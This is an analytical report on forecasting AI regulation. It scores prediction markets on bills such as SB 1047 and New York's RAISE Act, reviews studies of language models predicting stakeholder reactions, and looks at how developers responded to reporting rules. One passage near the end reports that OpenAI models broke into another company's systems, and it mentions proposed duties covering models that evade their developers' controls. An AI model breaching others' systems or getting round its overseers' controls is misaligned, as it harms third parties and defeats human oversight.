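The institute would also have had difficulty deciding whether the order met the question's requirement of a restriction on safety grounds. The government has not published the order, and Anthropic's account of it refers to "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A model that helps foreign hackers is arguably a danger to both safety and national security, but the institute would have had to rely on one party's description of a confidential letter.

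### Whether GPT-5.6 counted

The institute said it would watch what happened to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, which is a much more borderline case. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on June 26 to only about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved. The Commerce Department's testing center then examined it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the broad release followed on July 9.

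This time the government intervened before the public release and delayed it by 13 days. It is less clear whether the government *restricted* anything. OpenAI described the limits as voluntary and contrasted them with the order Anthropic received. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". But Tom's Hardware cites sources who say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously.

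On a strict reading, the answer is probably no. There is public evidence of a request and some pressure, but nobody has produced an order. The institute's post on its next wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, contains no ruling on the matter.

If the ruling went the other way, the restriction on GPT-5.6 would appear to have surprised the panel. It began 16 days after the survey closed, and the median expert's 25 percent, spread evenly over the two and a half years to the end of 2028, comes to less than 1 percent a month. That surprise would suggest that the experts knew little about what officials were planning, but it would not show that they were badly calibrated, since 25 percent by 2028 leaves room for an early event. The main disagreement the institute describes was about European powers and corporate restraint, while Tom's Hardware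 reports that the request to stagger the release came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, a small play-money market, has clearer criteria. It counts a restriction only if a government body legally requires it, whether or not the model is already out. On June 17 its price implied a 40 percent chance of such a restriction before 2027. An order to OpenAI like the one Anthropic received would count, but a request that OpenAI chose to accept would not. This wording is better for an official who wants to know how governments use their legal powers. It is less useful for predicting when companies will lose control over their release dates, because it excludes informal pressure and would therefore miss the GPT-5.6 case.

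### A share of votes reported as a probability

In November 2025, readers of LEAP's early results found a problem with another question. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. On average, experts predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose rapid progress. The institute at first incorrectly presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

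Suppose a panel will vote next year on whether developers have fully complied with a reporting rule, and two experts predict the share of "yes" votes. The first is certain that it will be 30 percent, so she answers 30. The second thinks it equally likely that 60 percent will vote yes or that nobody will, so he answers with the average, which is also 30. The first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will vote yes, while the second puts that chance at one-half. An official who took either answer to mean "a 30 percent chance of full compliance" would be misreading it.

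The organizers asked panelists to predict a later vote by the panel because progress in general has no official measure, and the vote gives them an outcome against which they can reward accurate answers. Prelec's truth serum also uses what people expect others to answer. The critics objected to the reporting, and the institute accepted the objection. By early December it had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid description. Anyone who uses a panel's numbers should check the original wording of the question, because a summary can report a different quantity from the one the panelists estimated.

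### Two bills on governors' desks

Forecasting platforms mostly ask questions with clear, public outcomes, so state bills suit them well. California's SB 1047 was the first big test. On September 20, 2024, ten days before Governor Gavin Newsom's deadline to act on the bill, Manifold's market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77 percent chance of a veto, 17 percent of his signature, and 6 percent of the bill becoming law without his signature. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

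The Metaculus forecast looks even more accurate, but mostly because forecasters had seen news of the veto. In Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), 118 forecasters gave the bill a final 1 percent chance of becoming law, and the question closed the day after the veto.

Traders had been much less sure a few weeks earlier. The opening post of the forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* contrasted the market's estimate with the much lower base rate for governors' vetoes, about 15 percent. Others replied that the bill was unusual because Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had publicly opposed it, and because Newsom had national ambitions and little to gain by angering the technology industry. One participant put the chance of a veto at 80 percent and another at 60.

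The second of these admitted that his large bet on Manifold was "in large part an emotional hedge". He apparently wanted the bill to pass and bet against it so he would win something if it failed. His trades still pushed the price in the direction he believed in, but much harder than his belief alone would have. A trader's hopes can therefore distort a price, as can their wealth or employer.

Forecasters did less well on New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. In Manifold's market *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, the probability that the bill would become law was 62 percent on October 13 and 70 percent on December 6, but only 43 percent on December 16, three days before she signed it.

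Some of that fall may have been a response to President Trump's order against state AI laws, signed on December 11. A second market, Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, shows another cause. It stood at 49 percent on December 16. When one trader there asked another whether there was news, the other said he knew of none and was going through inactive markets trying to "time decay them".

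Time decay means lowering the probability of an event as its deadline approaches without it happening. This makes sense for something like an earthquake, which is equally likely on any day, but much less for a decision that usually comes at the last moment. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, had pointed out that New York's procedure allowed Hochul to decide as late as New Year's Eve, and a trader in the same exchange expected her decision around Christmas. Two weeks of silence in December therefore gave almost no evidence of her intentions. The trader who lowered the price acknowledged that if he had missed something, the other could profit by correcting it.

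Forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site without betting, were just as unsettled. The last crowd forecast in its *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) was 59 percent, up from 31 percent the day before. A jump that large was probably a reaction to reports of a deal. If so, the earlier forecast is a fairer measure of what the crowd had foreseen.

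None of these questions covered what the law would require. Hochul signed the act after agreeing with the bill's sponsors on changes that were not yet in the text (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). A bill introduced on January 6 would bring the act largely into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Under Manifold's rules, amendments would not affect the outcome unless they produced a fundamentally different bill. A forecaster could therefore have been certain that the act would become law but badly wrong about what developers would have to report.

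### Federal rules and a court challenge

Before the 2024 election, Metaculus posted a rare conditional forecast about a reporting rule. *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* asked whether US reporting requirements for AI models would still be in place at the end of 2025. The 35 forecasters gave this a 29 percent chance. The page still showed that number on January 27, 2025, a week after Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110. Some forecasters may have thought the Commerce Department could keep collecting reports under the Defense Production Act, but it is at least as likely that they had stopped updating their forecasts. The answer was almost certainly no, because the department never issued its final rule and California's law took effect on January 1, 2026.

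In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd's final forecast was a 1 percent chance that Congress would enact a law substantively regulating AI before 2026, and no such law passed. The forecast was already 1 percent in July 2025, months before the deadline, though it was an easy one to make. The criteria excluded executive orders and new agency regulations under existing law. A company that relied on the question to judge its regulatory risk would have considered only Congress, but the measure that took Anthropic's models offline six months later came from an agency using export controls.

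An older Metaculus question, *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), did cover that kind of measure. It asked about limits on foreign access to the interfaces through which customers use AI models, and its 93 forecasters ended with a 1.9 percent chance of such limits before 2026. Mayer Brown calls the June 2026 letter "unprecedented", which implies that no such limits were imposed before 2026, as the forecasters expected. But the letter came less than six months after their deadline, and a planner who had treated such limits as a 2 percent risk would have been unprepared.

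Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asked whether a court would block any part of California's SB 53. On February 13, 2026, forecasters put the chance at 72 percent, up 13 points in a month. A temporary order against a single provision would have been enough, but a 72 percent chance still requires something like a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit and an 80 percent chance that it would succeed within eight months. That seems high for a law whose main duties are to publish documents and report incidents. The law was still in force in December, which suggests the answer was "no" but doesn't settle it, because a court could have blocked one provision and left the rest in force.

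The table scores each forecast on the date shown. The outcome of the last question is unconfirmed, so it has two possible scores.

| Question | Platform and date | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Manifold, September 20, 2024 | 77% | Vetoed | 0.05 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Metaculus, at closing, September 2024 | 1% | Did not | 0.00 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by January 1, 2026 | Manifold, October 13, 2025 | 62% | Signed December 19 | 0.14 |
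| Same question | Manifold, December 6, 2025 | 70% | Signed December 19 | 0.09 |
| Same question | Manifold, December 16, 2025 | 43% | Signed December 19 | 0.32 |
| RAISE Act signed by December 31, 2025 | Manifold, December 16, 2025 | 49% | Signed December 19 | 0.26 |
| RAISE Act becomes law before February 7, 2026 | Good Judgment Open, last forecast, exact date uncertain | 59% | Signed December 19 | 0.17 |
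| US model reporting rules survive 2025 if Trump wins | Metaculus, as shown January 27, 2025 | 29% | Almost certainly no | 0.09 |
| Congress regulates AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, at closing | 1% | Did not | 0.00 |
| Court blocks any part of SB 53 before October 10, 2026 | Good Judgment Open, February 13, 2026 | 72% | Unconfirmed | 0.08 if yes, 0.52 if no |

### Comparison with base rates

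A forecast is only worth paying for if it beats what an official could work out from past cases in a few minutes. The obvious baseline is the informal veto rate of about 15 percent from the forum discussion. Used as a forecast for SB 1047, it scores 0.72, far worse than Manifold's 0.05. Applied to New York as well, it gives the RAISE Act an 85 percent chance of becoming law and scores 0.02, better than any of the table's forecasts for that bill.

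Across the two bills, the base rate averages 0.37 and Manifold averages between 0.07 and 0.19, depending on which day's price is used for the RAISE Act. The traders did better entirely because they saw that SB 1047 was not an ordinary bill. They then seem to have treated the RAISE Act like SB 1047, when an ordinary bill would have been the better comparison.

A narrower base rate would not have helped much. By October 2025, Newsom had acted on two major AI safety bills, vetoing SB 1047 and signing SB 53. Using that 50% approval rate as the forecast for the RAISE Act gives a Brier score of 0.25.

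RAND's forecasters agreed with the base rate on federal legislation. Congress had never passed a comprehensive AI law, so anyone who assumed that this would continue would have matched their score of 0.00. That score shows that they avoided a mistake, but it isn't evidence that they could have predicted a year in which Congress did act.

### What four outcomes can show

The ten rows of the table contain only four settled outcomes, because seven of the rows concern two bills. The earliest forecasts for the four outcomes were 77, 62, 29 and 1 percent, with an average Brier score of 0.07. That is well below the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

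Part of this was luck. Even if all four probabilities had been exactly right, the expected average would have been 0.16. The actual average was better because all four outcomes fell on the side the forecasters favored, which would happen only about a third of the time (0.77 × 0.62 × 0.71 × 0.99). If the first three questions had been coin tosses, this would have happened about one time in eight. The record is therefore only weak evidence in the forecasters' favor, because it is less than three times as likely if they were well calibrated as it is if they knew nothing about the three uncertain questions.

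Adding the SB 53 question as a fifth outcome keeps the average score at 0.07 if a court blocked part of the law, but raises it to 0.16 if no court did. Using Manifold's December 16 price for the RAISE Act instead of its October price raises the four-question average from 0.07 to 0.12. Because a platform or a critic could choose the dates that suited them, a fair comparison would fix the scoring date in advance, for example at 30 days before each deadline.

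The outcomes are also related. Trump's election decided what happened to the federal reporting rules, and his December 2025 order added uncertainty to both the RAISE Act and the SB 53 question. A forecaster who misjudged how far his administration would go in fighting state laws could have been wrong about several outcomes at once. The four outcomes therefore provide less information than four independent ones would, and very little about questions in a different political climate, such as the one that will follow the change of control in Congress in January 2027.

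### How rarely anyone asked about developers

Every forecast in the table is about a governor, a president, Congress or a court. The SB 53 question comes closest to forecasting a developer's reaction, because a developer could have brought the case. But the federal government could have brought it too, and the question did not distinguish between them.

SB 1047 prompted a few forecasting questions about developers. The Manifold page on Newsom's decision also lists a market on whether, if the bill passed, at least two AI organizations would move significant operations out of California and blame the bill. It was priced at 12 percent. In another market, traders put the chance that Greg Tanaka would take his company out of the state at 21 percent, so they evidently doubted his statement that he would. *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024) similarly judged it "unlikely"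 that AI firms would leave. A third market, Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop*, was about whether the state would later raise the threshold.

Because of the veto, none of these forecasts can be checked, including the 12 percent one. The analysts' "unlikely" would have been hard to score even without the veto. One market on the page did have its condition met. Traders gave a 61 percent chance that, if the bill failed, someone would release an open-source model by January 1, 2027 that the bill would have covered. This market is about what developers do without a rule, and resolving it could still depend on a compute total that only the developer knows.

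Platforms have practical reasons to avoid questions about compliance. The signing or veto of a bill is public within hours and undisputed, while a company's filing may be confidential, and "full compliance" can take years to establish. But lawsuits, signatures on voluntary codes and public product withdrawals are as easy to check as a veto. Platforms could ask about these under a rule that has already passed, so the questions would not become void. SB 53, for example, has been in force since January 2026, and "Will a developer sue to block it this year?" would have had a clear answer whatever the courts did.

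## Language models as predictors of stakeholder reactions

Forecasting sites have rarely asked how developers will react to a reporting rule, but an official can ask a language model at almost no cost. The official can also have the model play the developer, a union or a regulator, an exercise that takes hours with human role-players. Researchers have begun to compare such answers with what actually happened, but mostly using models that are now well out of date.

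### Predicting who gains and who loses

In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 published expert analyses. For each policy, they give a model the title and a short summary, after deleting phrases such as "signed into law". In some tests they add profiles of the parties or a list of earlier events. The model predicts whether the policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether it will benefit or harm each group. They use evidence dated after the decision only to establish the right answers.

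Plain accuracy would be a poor score for the second prediction. The typical policy affects about 14 percent of the 34 roles on the researchers' list, such as chipmakers and AI labs, so a model that named nobody would be right 86 percent of the time. They use the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the named groups that the policy affects, and recall is the share of the affected groups that the model names. If a rule affects five groups and a model names ten, including four of the five, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.53. Naming all 34 roles every time gives perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.25.

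To score predictions of benefit or harm, the researchers compute F1 separately for each answer and average the two scores to get macro-F1. On the 34 roles, always giving the more common answer achieves 64 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.39.

One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by training it further on examples with known answers from policies dated before 2024. It then compared this model with much larger models that were given only a prompt, using 644 records from 2024 onwards and 12 broad categories of stakeholder.

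| Model | Who is affected (F1) | Benefit or harm (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompt only | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3, shown similar earlier policies | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompt only | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, shown similar earlier policies | 0.43 | 0.66 |

This is a large gain for a model that fits on one consumer graphics card, but some of it may come from the model learning how the test's labels were made. Automatic processes, including a language model that read the expert analyses, produced many of those labels, and the training examples seem to have similar origins. Fine-tuning raised macro-F1 only from 0.61 to 0.69 on 260 cases about named organizations that a person had researched. The tests differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Human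 labels are also uncertain. Two people who labeled the same 90 cases agreed on 72 percent of them, although they almost always agreed when both saw a clear benefit or harm.

### One prompt against many agents

Le and colleagues compared a single prompt covering every stakeholder role with separate agents, each a copy of the model instructed to reason only from one party's interests. On 153 policies, the single prompt did better with all three models tested. Its macro-F1 for benefit or harm was between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the separate agents. On who is affected, the separate agents' F1 was between 0.25 and 0.28, hardly better than naming every stakeholder. The single prompt likely did better because a model given all the roles together can compare them.

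Letting the agents talk to each other didn't consistently help. Reading one another's answers and revising once changed their scores by at most 0.02. In a test on 20 policies, 20 rounds of targeted lobbying messages lowered one model's macro-F1 by 0.09. Discussion helped slightly in a small pilot where each agent saw only the clause that applied to it, correcting three of 74 answers and making none worse. This fits the earlier evidence that panels of models gain from discussion when their members have read different documents, though three corrected answers are too few to show much.

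Human groups who acted out disputes predicted decisions much better than individuals did. Those groups negotiated towards a decision, while the agents judged effects, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, an official can't assume that simulated negotiators will share the human groups' advantage.

Another experiment suggests that merely mentioning an option can sway a simulated developer's choice. The researchers took 121 proposals for joint action that DeepSeek-V3 agents had accepted and replayed the moment of decision with different prompts. The agent took the action 5.8 percent of the time when the prompt contained no proposal, 35.5 percent when it included the partner's full argument, and 40.5 percent when it only mentioned the action as an option. If an official asks a simulated company whether it would comply, sue or leave the state, the answer may depend heavily on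 which options she lists, so it would be better to ask first without a list.

### Effects are not actions

A forecaster can correctly predict that a rule will harm a company without knowing how the company will respond. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 plainly harmed Anthropic, but an official who foresaw the harm could not have predicted from that alone whether the company would obey.

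In one PolicyCast experiment, DeepSeek-V3 predicted what public action each stakeholder would take, but PolicyCast used these predictions only to infer whether the policy helped or hurt that stakeholder. This method had a macro-F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.56 for asking about benefit or harm directly. PolicyCast did not compare the predicted actions with real ones, so the high scores in the table do not measure whether a model can predict a lawsuit, a signature or a missing report.

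### Predicting whether a bill passes

The third target, passage, is a reaction by a public body. PolicyCast scores it by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that the model predicts correctly. Of the 99 bills in the test, 38 passed. Predicting that every bill fails would be right 62 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

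| What the forecast uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| The bill's text | 0.80 |
| The text and a list of earlier events | 0.89 |
| A discussion among eight agents, then a summary | 0.96 |

The crude rule, which considers only which legislature has the bill, works because Congress passes so few bills. Of the 558 AI bills the researchers found in Congress since 2015, 14 (2.5 percent) became law. A model that read the bill's text did worse than the rule, even though its prompt included the 2.5 percent figure. With information about earlier events, the model again did better than the rule, but a difference of 0.03 on this scale amounts to only two to four bills.

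The top score is the least trustworthy because it relies on models trained after 64 percent of the bills, so their training data may have included the outcomes. Hindsight may also have influenced the lists of earlier events, since the researchers took most of them from analyses published after the bill's date. Even GPT-3.5, whose training data supposedly ends in September 2021, gave answers that suggested information about later events on four of six questions about 2023 onwards. Either its training data included later material or the questions revealed too much.

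GPT-3.5 dates from 2023 and the other main models from 2024. Today's models would probably do better, but their training data also covers nearly all of these policies, so a high score on the same bills would be hard to interpret. The clean way to test a current model is to record its forecasts before the decisions are made and score them afterward.

### Writing the public's comments in advance

Filing a comment is one way to react to a proposed rule, and American agencies publish most of the comments they get. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million of these comments, along with the proposals and final rules of 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026. Nearly three-quarters went to the Federal Communications Commission, many through mass campaigns, and the main analysis leaves them out. It also groups near-identical letters so that a campaign with 50,000 copies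 counts once.

For 558 rulemakings, the researchers showed five models the proposed provisions and asked what points commenters would make. Another model then judged whether each point matched one from a real comment. Without special prompting, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points did. The models predicted 27 to 40 percent of the points that commenters actually made. The judging model may have made errors, although a person who checked 52 of its decisions agreed with 87 percent of them.

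Asking GPT-5 to write in turn as seven kinds of commenter increased its coverage of the points commenters actually raised from 38 to 60 percent, mostly because the models write several times as much when asked this way. An official who wants a checklist of possible objections might accept this method even though about four in five items on the list would be points nobody raised.

The models are much worse at predicting how strongly people will oppose a proposal. Only 5 percent of GPT-5 mini's points were outright opposition, compared with 30 percent of the human points, and 86 percent were requests for changes, compared with 44 percent. The models' points also covered nearly every provision, while people commented on fewer than half. A drafter relying on the models would expect many requests for changes and little outright opposition, and would have little idea which clause would draw the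 strongest objections.

When a model and a commenter made a point about the same thing, the researchers checked whether they took the same side. Four of the five models agreed with labor unions less often than with any other group. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with unions 26 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 38 percent, GPT-5 mini 48 percent and GPT-5 61 percent. Each of the four agreed most often with either government or industry. The fifth and smallest model agreed least with expert organizations. Three-quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' points.

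Telling a GPT model to write as a union changed its agreement with real unions by only a few points. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other rulemakings helped more, raising its overall match with commenters from 18 to 25 percent, so missing information seems to limit the models more than missing instructions. GPT-5 also had a smaller gap between unions and industry (61 against 68 percent), which is encouraging for newer models. For an AI reporting rule, the models' bias toward industry would probably lead an official to misjudge unions and advocacy groups more than developers. But the "industry" in these data is mostly airlines, hospitals, manufacturers and similar businesses, so a model that matches their comments may still mispredict those of AI companies.

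### Base rates for agencies

DOCKET may be more useful to a forecaster for its data on regulators. In rulemakings that had both a proposal and a final rule, agencies kept 57 percent of the proposed provisions and dropped 43 percent. Based on the counts in Spangher and colleagues' paper, about 49 percent survived unchanged and 8 percent survived with modifications.

Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports a much lower survival rate than the DOCKET team's. Across 954 pairs of proposed and final rules, 32 percent of obligations survived in recognizable wording. The two rates differ partly because Leahey's software matches sentences by their wording, so an obligation that an agency thoroughly rewrote counts as lost, while the DOCKET team had a language model judge whether two provisions corresponded. Leahey's survival rate also varies widely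 by agency; it was 57 percent for the Treasury and 19 percent for the Interior Department. In both datasets, agencies were over five times as likely to drop a provision as to amend it, which is evidence against expecting a rule to soften gradually.

These rates apply only if there is a final rule. None of the provisions in the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal survived, for example. If an official thinks a proposal has a 60 percent chance of becoming final, each provision has a 0.6 × 0.57 = 34 percent chance of becoming law at DOCKET's rate. DOCKET's rules are also an odd comparison for AI rules, because the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration wrote 60 percent of them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted the AI proposal, has no separate entry.

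The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a related provision that the agency had changed or added after the proposal. For changed provisions, the agency used the commenter's wording in 11 percent of pairs and addressed the concern in its own words in another 12 percent. For added provisions, the shares were 26 and 32 percent, respectively. In one case, a commenter noted that a restricted airspace would be active fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule capped its use at 36 days.

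A person checking the labels confirmed 80 percent of the apparent borrowings but also found borrowed language in most of a small group of cases labeled as having none, so the true rates could be higher. These rates don't measure the odds that a given comment will change a rule, because every pair in the sample involves a provision that the agency altered or added, and agencies leave most surviving provisions alone. The gap between 11 and 26 percent does suggest that a developer's lawyers have a better chance of supplying a definition of "incident" where a draft has none than of rewording an existing one.

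### Estimating the hours of compliance

Models can also estimate what a rule would cost a company, which affects how hard the company will resist. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours needed under two California privacy rules and the Commerce Department's reporting proposal. The paper was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to favor lighter regulation. The table gives first-year hours per company. For risk assessments, Rinehart reports one range for Claude and Grok together.

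| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Commerce Department, AI reporting (2024) | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart's figures only partly support his conclusion that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did and that officials are probably too optimistic. Claude's and Grok's estimates were always above the official one, but ChatGPT's was below it for the reporting proposal, as was most of ChatGPT's range for automated decisions. The evidence is stronger for later years. California expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 hours and the other two models 150 to 240.

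For the reporting proposal, the models' estimates differ by a factor of four. The official figure of 333 hours per company is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on Rinehart's assumption that 15 companies would share the bureau's total. If five companies shared it, each would spend 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's figure. Several trade associations told the bureau that its total was too low, though they had an interest in saying so.

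We can't tell which estimate was closest, because the rule never took effect and no company recorded its hours. Agencies have tended to overestimate total costs, which is some reason to doubt that the highest estimate is the most accurate. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the models as a rough check. That is a reasonable use for them, particularly if an official asks for the hours by task and shows the breakdown to someone who has filed such reports.

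### The near tie with professional forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast well in general, which might seem inconsistent with the results so far. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

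Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on a separate benchmark. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, doubted in 2025 that models could compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*). The performance of PolicyCast's older models therefore doesn't show that current systems can't forecast policy.

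A better reason for caution is that AI reporting rules have only a handful of precedents. The typical questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, for which there is a long run of past figures and plenty of commentary. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly says that databases can settle many of ForecastBench's questions, while clients bring harder problems with sparser data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the difference it describes is real. But the Metaculus questions also included whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date, a private corporate decision much like the decision to sue. An official would learn more from results on questions of that kind alone than from the overall average.

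Some of the bots' skill may also come from market prices, since ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price on some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that clearly beat the price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. Matching a good market is useful when there is one, but most candidate rules have no market.

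The choice of bot also matters. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the top ten trailed by 0.26. In the spring contest, the professionals faced the bots that had finished at the top of the leaderboard, which gives the bots some benefit of hindsight. An official choosing a system today for a question about next year can't see how the systems will rank.

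Even a true tie is weak evidence of how well a bot would answer questions that depend on private information, such as a developer's training compute, because a bot with only public evidence is as limited as any other outsider.

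## What developers did once the rules applied

Developers have now signed, refused to sign, sued over and worked under several reporting rules, so forecasters can compare what developers said earlier with what they did. Signatures and lawsuits are public, so anyone can check a forecast about them. But whether a developer reports an incident depends on facts it may not disclose and on how its lawyers interpret the rule's definitions.

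### Signing the European code

The European Commission published the final Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Five large American developers had to decide quickly whether to sign.

| Developer | Earlier statement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that it might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then took this back within days | Signed |
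| Anthropic | Proposed, days before the code appeared, that the law should make frontier developers publish safety frameworks | Signed |
| Google | Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the draft code a step in the wrong direction in February 2025 | Signed, repeating some objections |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, had called for AI safety regulation for years | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
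| Meta | Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that it would not sign the draft as it stood | Refused |

A question such as "Will xAI sign the code?" could have resolved either way, so xAI is best left out when scoring these statements. A prediction that the companies that attacked the draft would refuse to sign and the others would sign would have been right about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but wrong about Google. A prediction that all four would sign, regardless of their statements, would also have been right three times out of four.

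She could have done better by separating opinions from intentions. Kaplan said what Meta would do, while Walker only said what he thought of the text, which the drafters later changed. When Google signed, Walker still warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Google may have decided that an agreed way of showing compliance was worth the trouble. Meta's refusal didn't exempt it from the AI Act, so Meta must show compliance in other ways, as xAI does for copyright and transparency.

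A signature is weak evidence that a developer complies with the Act itself, which also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that several major companies appeared slow to do so. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that in September the Commission was still seeking more transparency from developers that had published no summary. Anyone can check whether a summary is online, so forecasting sites could have posted a question about each company's compliance with this duty.

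### Positions on the American rules

Neither the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal nor SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that year, ever took effect, so neither can show whether companies meant what they told the government. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter, arguing that safety rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta was particularly worried about openly released models. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said California should probably pass the bill.

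SB 53, the law that replaced it, is a better test. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements, but its letter did not name the bill. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI "once fought". A researcher building a dataset of company positions could reasonably record OpenAI's as either "opposed" or "wanted changes", and that choice would affect the accuracy of any forecast based on the data.

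*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, before Newsom signed it. Meta then called the signed version a positive step, which is weak evidence of how the company would have reacted to the original text.

In August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to Constantin. A forecaster relying on OpenAI's letters from 2024 and 2025 would probably not have predicted this request. But OpenAI may have changed its position less than it seems, since it had good reason to help write a stricter law if one was coming anyway. It wanted the new duty to cover a narrow class of conduct, in which a model could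 get past an outside party's security and compromise confidential information. LawAI has proposed a much broader duty that would also cover near misses and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a political group that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores. His donations don't establish the company's position, but they were a sign of resistance that a forecaster who read only press releases would have missed. The act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

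### Lawsuits and threats to leave

At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Earlier lawsuits by X, Musk's social media company, would have been a better guide to whether xAI would sue than his support for SB 1047. X sued California in 2023 over a law that made platforms disclose how they moderate content, won an appeal in 2024, and sued New York over a similar law in 2025. A forecaster could have started from how often Musk's companies had challenged disclosure laws. That comparison is easier to choose in hindsight, but the earlier lawsuits were public when xAI filed its own.

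Developers have mostly not carried out their threats to leave. OpenAI still operates in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco almost a year after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's warning about SB 1047 may still have been right, because that bill would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53, including annual outside audits.

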